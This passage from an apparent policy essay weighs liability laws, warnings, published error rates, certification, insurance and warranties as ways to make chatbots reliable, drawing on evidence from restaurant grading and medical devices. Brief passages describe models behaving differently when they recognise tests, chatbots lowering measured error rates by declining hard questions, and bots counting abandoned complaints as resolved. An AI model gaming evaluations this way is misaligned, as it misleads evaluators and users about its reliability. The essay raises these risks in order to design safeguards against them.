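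In May 2026, the sponsors narrowed the bill to chatbots that impersonate a licensed professional. Users could no longer sue under it, but the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, and displaying a notice would still be no defence. A firm could comply by training its chatbot never to pose as a doctor or pharmacist, even if the chatbot kept giving the same wrong doses. The amended bill therefore addresses false credentials instead of advice, and false credentials affect how much people trust an answer but not how often it is right. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows the bill going to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026.

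New York has been stricter about children. Levy reports that a law signed in October 2026 bans companion chatbots, from 1 January, from a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour towards users under 18. Because the law bans the behaviour itself, a firm has to change the chatbot.

In Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Under this bill, the man could bring several claims, and the notice would matter most to the claim that the firm had failed to warn him. The firm might even win that one without a notice, because the bill requires no warning about a risk that is "open and obvious" to an ordinary user, and a court might decide that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. (For users under 18, it would have to presume the opposite.)

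He could also argue that the design was defective. He would normally need to identify a reasonable alternative design, as under the *Restatement (Third)*, but the bill drops this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Terms of service could not waive his rights or unreasonably limit the firm's liability. Some limits would still be allowed, but limiting liability to $10 for a damaged liver would be very hard to defend.

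The two bills cover more kinds of harm than the European directive. The table assumes a court treats the wrong answer as a fault in the software rather than as information. For S5668, "yes" means the business could not disclaim liability.

| What the wrong answer causes | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | S5668 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user takes an overdose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user gives someone else an overdose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
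| The user loses money on a refund | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger loses their good name | No | Yes | No |

Durbin argues that lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Josh Hawley's Senate office. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) replies that the legislation, the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. Congress has not had to choose between this bill and the RISE Act, since neither has advanced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in August 2026.

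### False answers about people, and cars that drive themselves

European data-protection law protects some of the people the product directive leaves out. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and a false accusation against a named person is inaccurate personal data. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of the EU's data-protection authorities welcomed OpenAI's warnings that output could be wrong, because they help people avoid misreading it. But the task force concluded that such warnings were not enough to meet the duty of accuracy.

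The task force did not say how accurate a chatbot would have to be. A language model produces its answers from probabilities, so a developer can't correct one false sentence as easily as a bank corrects a customer's address. The law also doesn't help someone who gets a wrong answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller, because that dose is not personal data.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in stopping a firm from relying on its users' attention. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody watches the road. The safety standard must aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The person may still have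 to take over when the car signals them to.

The Act also makes it an offence for a carmaker to use marketing that is likely to make people think a car they have to supervise can drive itself. A carmaker can still sell driver assistance with a reminder to watch the road, but it can't present that as self-driving. The government says it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

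British lawmakers could draw this line because a car either needs a driver's attention or doesn't. How much checking a chatbot's answer needs varies by question, so a similar law for chatbots would have to list the uses, such as drug doses, for which a firm may not leave the checking to the user. Lawmakers would also have to choose a standard of accuracy, and for drug doses the obvious candidate is a competent pharmacist's accuracy.

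## Evidence on rules that reward measured reliability

A standard for chatbots, such as being as accurate as a competent pharmacist, can improve them only if someone can measure whether they meet it and firms lose money when their chatbots fall short. The best evidence on rules like this comes from restaurants, hospitals and medical devices, where researchers could compare sellers before and after a rule changed.

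### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Less than a month later, the county voted to make restaurants post their hygiene grades. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, and from January 1998 they also left a grade card to display in the window. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For lower scores, the card showed the number.

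Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) reports that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before restaurants had to display grade cards. Afterward, revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 a year more than a B. As Spence's model would predict, owners gained from better hygiene only once customers could see it.

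The average restaurant hygiene score rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but Jin and Leslie attribute only 4.4 of those points to the compulsory grade cards. A new marking scheme in July 1997 had added about 8 points, presumably without improving hygiene. AI benchmark scores can likewise rise without any gain in reliability when testers revise the questions.

Inspectors might also have become more lenient, especially with a restaurant one point short of an A. Jin and Leslie's main evidence against this was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. That finding became famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

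Later work has cast doubt on the finding that restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26. A large salmonella outbreak had pushed up admissions in Southern California around 1994, and they were already falling when the cards were introduced. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading also produced an "effect". In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

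Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. The cards therefore gave owners a reason to clean, but without the hospital result it is harder to rule out that inspectors gave higher scores for the same conditions.

When Ho and colleagues were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning were so rare and erratic that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. A study of whether a rule reduced overdoses caused by chatbots would probably have the same problem. Error rates are much easier to measure, because a tester can ask a chatbot as many questions as necessary. With 1,000 questions, a measured error rate of 4% is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the chatbot in the earlier examples from its repaired version at 1%.

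A later project in San Francisco tested a targeted warning on the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on the site cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. An alert that appeared only on the pages of low scorers cut them by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some of them fixed the problem. A notice on every restaurant's page saying that kitchens can be dirty would not have given owners the same incentive to fix hygiene problems.

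### Surgeons who chose easier patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

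Heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have bypass surgery, but only if they were relatively healthy. Bypass patients became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, as measured by their hospital stays and spending in the previous year, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients benefited slightly. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

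The adjustment failed because surgeons know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic although one is much sicker, and a surgeon who turns away the sicker one gets a better score. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

Several earlier studies found that the report cards greatly improved care, but those studies counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues also counted heart attack patients who did not have it.

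A chatbot can improve its error rate in the same way by declining difficult questions. In an earlier example, 3 of the 4 errors in 100 answers were among 5 legal citations. If the chatbot declines those 5 questions, only 1 of its remaining 95 answers is wrong, so its error rate is almost the same as the repaired version's. Declining is better than inventing a court case, but the user still has no citation. A firm that publishes an error rate should therefore also publish the share of questions its chatbot declined, and someone other than the firm should choose the questions.

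The report cards did have one clear benefit, which was to help match patients with hospitals. Very ill heart attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which probably treat them better. Publishing AI tools' error rates by topic could similarly direct people with legal questions to a specialised tool.

### Lawsuits over medical devices

Liability can reward reliability without a public score, because the firm pays when its product hurts someone. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied liability's effect on medical technology, and their most worrying case began with artificial jaw joints.

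DuPont supplied a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont because it could still pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market altogether. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents on other medical devices, even when jaw and breast implants were excluded. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

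In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover four or five years later.

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again, because many start-ups depend on a few large suppliers. If patients could sue a model's developer whenever a health start-up went bankrupt, the developer might stop selling to health start-ups. The comparison is weaker for a developer that runs its own chatbot, which it can't easily give up. DuPont could give up implants at little cost because they were a tiny part of its business.

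Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves did less damage to innovation. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a firm was about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product in the affected category. The drop was about half as large for other firms in the category. Launches recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, the firms' other product categories did not suffer, and patenting did not slow.

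Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and a smaller share of their reported problems were serious. They were probably safer, but Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device, and doctors may have avoided using the new ones on their sickest patients.

Seven years covers many generations of AI models, so a similar slowdown would do more harm with chatbots. Part of the delay may have occurred because lawyers advise firms to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the other side can use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. The EU's new product liability directive prohibits drawing that conclusion from an improvement alone.

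Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept millions of accident reports on roughly 100 categories of medical device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo also found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while hidden ones made no difference. If AI errors stay hidden, liability may put little pressure on firms. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that the United States has no standard, compulsory system for reporting AI failures.

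Holding professionals responsible can also increase demand for safer tools. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell in American states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at about 14% in states that capped damages for harm such as pain and suffering. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits are more willing to pay for technology that prevents injuries. Fines for lawyers who file invented citations may similarly increase demand for reliable AI tools, but they do little for someone who asks a chatbot about his own painkillers, because he has no client who could sue him.

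*Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that medical device approvals rose in high-risk categories relative to low-risk ones after a 2008 Supreme Court decision protected makers of the most strictly reviewed devices from many lawsuits. Liability may have been holding back useful devices, dangerous ones or both, and the number of approvals doesn't show which.

### Independent tests and certificates

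AI's closest equivalent to a restaurant hygiene card is an independent test with a published error rate. If buyers use the results, a firm that reduces its errors wins customers. In a laboratory market set up by Erlei and colleagues, showing people accuracy scores helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Real users are less likely to see a score, because no rule requires firms to show AA-Omniscience results next to the box where users type.

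Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise problems with relying on such tests. They note that tests usually measure a model alone, while harm depends on who uses it and how, as Bean and colleagues' health experiment showed. Advanced models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently when tested. Los Angeles inspectors dealt with a similar problem by arriving at random times. An AI tester could check a random sample of real conversations, if users agreed and the firm could not choose the sample.

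The third problem is that publishing a firm's weaknesses gives evidence to anyone who sues it, a risk that silent competitors avoid. A rule requiring every firm to publish the same figures would remove the advantage of staying silent.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that an independent certifier check a firm's internal controls and what happens to people who use its system, then summarize the results in a label buyers can understand. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which is promoting the idea, and it offers no evidence that certification has made AI systems more reliable.

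A certificate with a single pass mark gives a firm no reason to improve once it has passed. By the end of 1998, about 70% of Los Angeles restaurants scored above 90, so customers could no longer learn much from an A about which of them was cleanest. Publishing an error rate avoids this problem because customers can still see the difference between 2% and 1%.

A firm could also ask for a certificate with a narrow scope, such as one that covers questions about shop opening hours when many of its chatbot's users ask about medicines. The certifier could prevent this by basing the scope on what users ask. Even then, the firm may work only on what the certificate measures. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported a similar warning from Leslie about grading health insurers, which might pursue the best grade even if the criteria "were not the ideal ones".

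### Insurers that leave AI out

Insurance rewards reliability if the insurer charges less for a safer product. In the economic example, an insurer that charged each firm its own expected losses would lower the premium by $1.35 per use after the 60-cent repair. If the insurer charged every chatbot maker the same premium, the repair would save the firm nothing. The firm would have less reason to make the repair than an uninsured firm would, because the insurer would pay the damages.

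An insurer needs error rates and a history of claims to set individual premiums. Many American insurers are instead adding exclusions, clauses that remove AI losses from a policy. In July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers seemed to be preparing to add them. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), there were 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August, and no state-licensed insurer had a product to replace the lost cover.

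The exclusions affect ordinary businesses that use AI as well as firms that make it. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses exclude. Some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI instead, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

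A blanket AI exclusion in an insurance policy treats a chatbot with a 1% error rate the same as one with a 4% error rate, so it doesn't directly reward the better product. It may do so indirectly, because a business that must pay for AI errors itself has more reason to choose a reliable tool. But this requires the business to know it has lost cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that most businesses don't know. Kenneally also says that standard cybersecurity measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents, which would leave insurers without a familiar checklist for pricing the risk. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so it benefits if they find AI hard to price.

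A firm can also get a low premium by describing its product narrowly. If it insures the product as a "writing assistant" and the product recommends a dangerous drug dose, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the victim may get nothing if the firm is too small to pay.

### Warranties and payment for correct answers

A customer could instead pay only for correct results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that AI companies will increasingly sell outcomes rather than software, and that a company's value will depend on its ability to insure and guarantee those outcomes. The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure how such contracts perform.

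Payment per correct answer is too weak an incentive when errors do much more harm than a correct answer is worth. The chatbot in the economic example already earned money only for correct answers, and repairing it raised revenue by just 5 cents per use.

A warranty that also pays the user for a wrong answer gives the firm a stronger incentive. With the same numbers, the 60-cent repair is worthwhile if the firm pays about $20 per error and every affected user claims. If the warranty covers the full $50 of harm, the repair is worthwhile only if at least 40% of them claim. In the experiments on checking, people caught only about a third of the AI's errors, although real users would discover some of the others when the harm occurred.

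Catalini and colleagues see a similar limit. They argue that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results in seconds. Warranties are also easiest to offer for such products, but customers who can see the errors already put pressure on the firm. A warranty would be more valuable for advice on tenancy law, where someone would first have to pay a lawyer to establish that the answer was wrong. Catalini and colleagues warn against using another AI to check the answers, because the two systems may share blind spots.

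The contract also has to define a correct result. If the maker of a customer-service bot is paid for each resolved complaint, it could count complaints as resolved when customers gave up, and it could pass difficult ones to human staff, much as the surgeons turned away difficult patients. A buyer can prevent some of this by sampling closed cases and setting a price for every case the bot receives, including those it passes on.

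### Five designs compared

Rules could also let a warning reduce a firm's responsibility only if tests show that it changes what users do. ChatGPT's standard notice would probably fail this test, since it had no detectable effect on behaviour in the experiments.

If the test measured only a change in behaviour, the weak warning in the economic example would pass, even though it prevents only a ninth of the harm. The strong warning prevents two thirds, but only by making users reject right answers along with wrong ones. A better test would count both the wrong answers that users still accept and the right ones they reject. Lawmakers could also require the warning to prevent as much harm as the repair it replaces, which prevents three quarters of the harm in the example. The targeted warning about legal citations would meet that standard if users checked those answers and caught 3 out of 4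 errors overall. The trial would need to run for months, because people may stop noticing a warning.

The next table compares this rule with four others.

| Design | Does repair pay? | Does an ineffective warning pay? | Who bears the remaining harm? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning-discharges rule | Only if buyers notice the improvement | Yes | Users | Harm that a cheap repair would have prevented |
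| Non-waivable liability | Yes, if it costs less than the damages it saves | No | The firm, for harm the law covers and victims can prove | Legal fees and withdrawn products |
| Repair before warning | Yes, if a court or regulator would find the repair reasonable | Only if no reasonable repair exists | Users, once the firm has made reasonable repairs | Disputes between experts over what was reasonable |
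| Warning counts only if tests show that it works | Yes, if it costs less than an effective warning | No, if the test measures harm | Users if the warning passes, otherwise the firm | Long trials and users' time spent checking |
| Published error rates with warranty or insurance | Yes, if buyers compare the rates, or if payouts or premiums follow them | No, unless it discourages claims | The firm or its insurer up to the limit, then users and strangers | Testing, checking claims and preventing gaming |

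The rules can work together. Published error rates would help an injured person prove that a competitor had a safer design, and would give insurers a basis for setting premiums. Non-waivable liability would give firms a reason to buy the insurance.

### Products that liability could remove

Non-waivable liability can drive out a product that does more good than harm, because the firm pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a free chatbot earns 10 cents in advertising per answer. A right answer is worth $5 to the user, a wrong one does $50 of harm, and 4% are wrong. The average answer then gives users $4.80 of benefit and does $2.00 of harm, a net gain of $2.80. But the firm would pay $2.00 in damages to earn 10 cents, so it would shut the chatbot down. It would do the same at a 1% error rate, because damages would still average 50 cents per answer.

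Strict rules could also leave the market to a few large companies. A large firm can survive a $10 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, and the start-up may be unable to get insurance.

Supporters of liability can reply that a firm has options besides paying for every error or closing down. If most of the $2.00 of harm comes from a few topics, such as drug doses, the chatbot can decline those questions or check its answers against a reliable database. The firm can also charge for the service, although some people who benefit from it couldn't afford it.

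Evidence from medical devices supports a narrower form of the objection. Innovation suffered most when patients sued suppliers for another company's product, and lawmakers can exempt such suppliers while still holding the company that designed the product responsible. The EU's directive similarly exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business. Lawsuits against device makers themselves temporarily slowed new products, but only in the categories involved.

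The reply is less convincing for small developers. If a start-up can't afford to compensate a patient for liver damage, the patient bears the loss, so exempting the start-up from liability doesn't reduce the harm. But if the law required every developer to carry insurance and no insurer would sell it, small developers would have to leave the market even if their products were reliable. Lawmakers could limit the requirement to uses that can cause serious injury, and delay it until insurers have enough data to set a price.

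Free health advice is the hardest case, because people with no doctor or pharmacist to ask may guess at a dose if a chatbot declines to answer.
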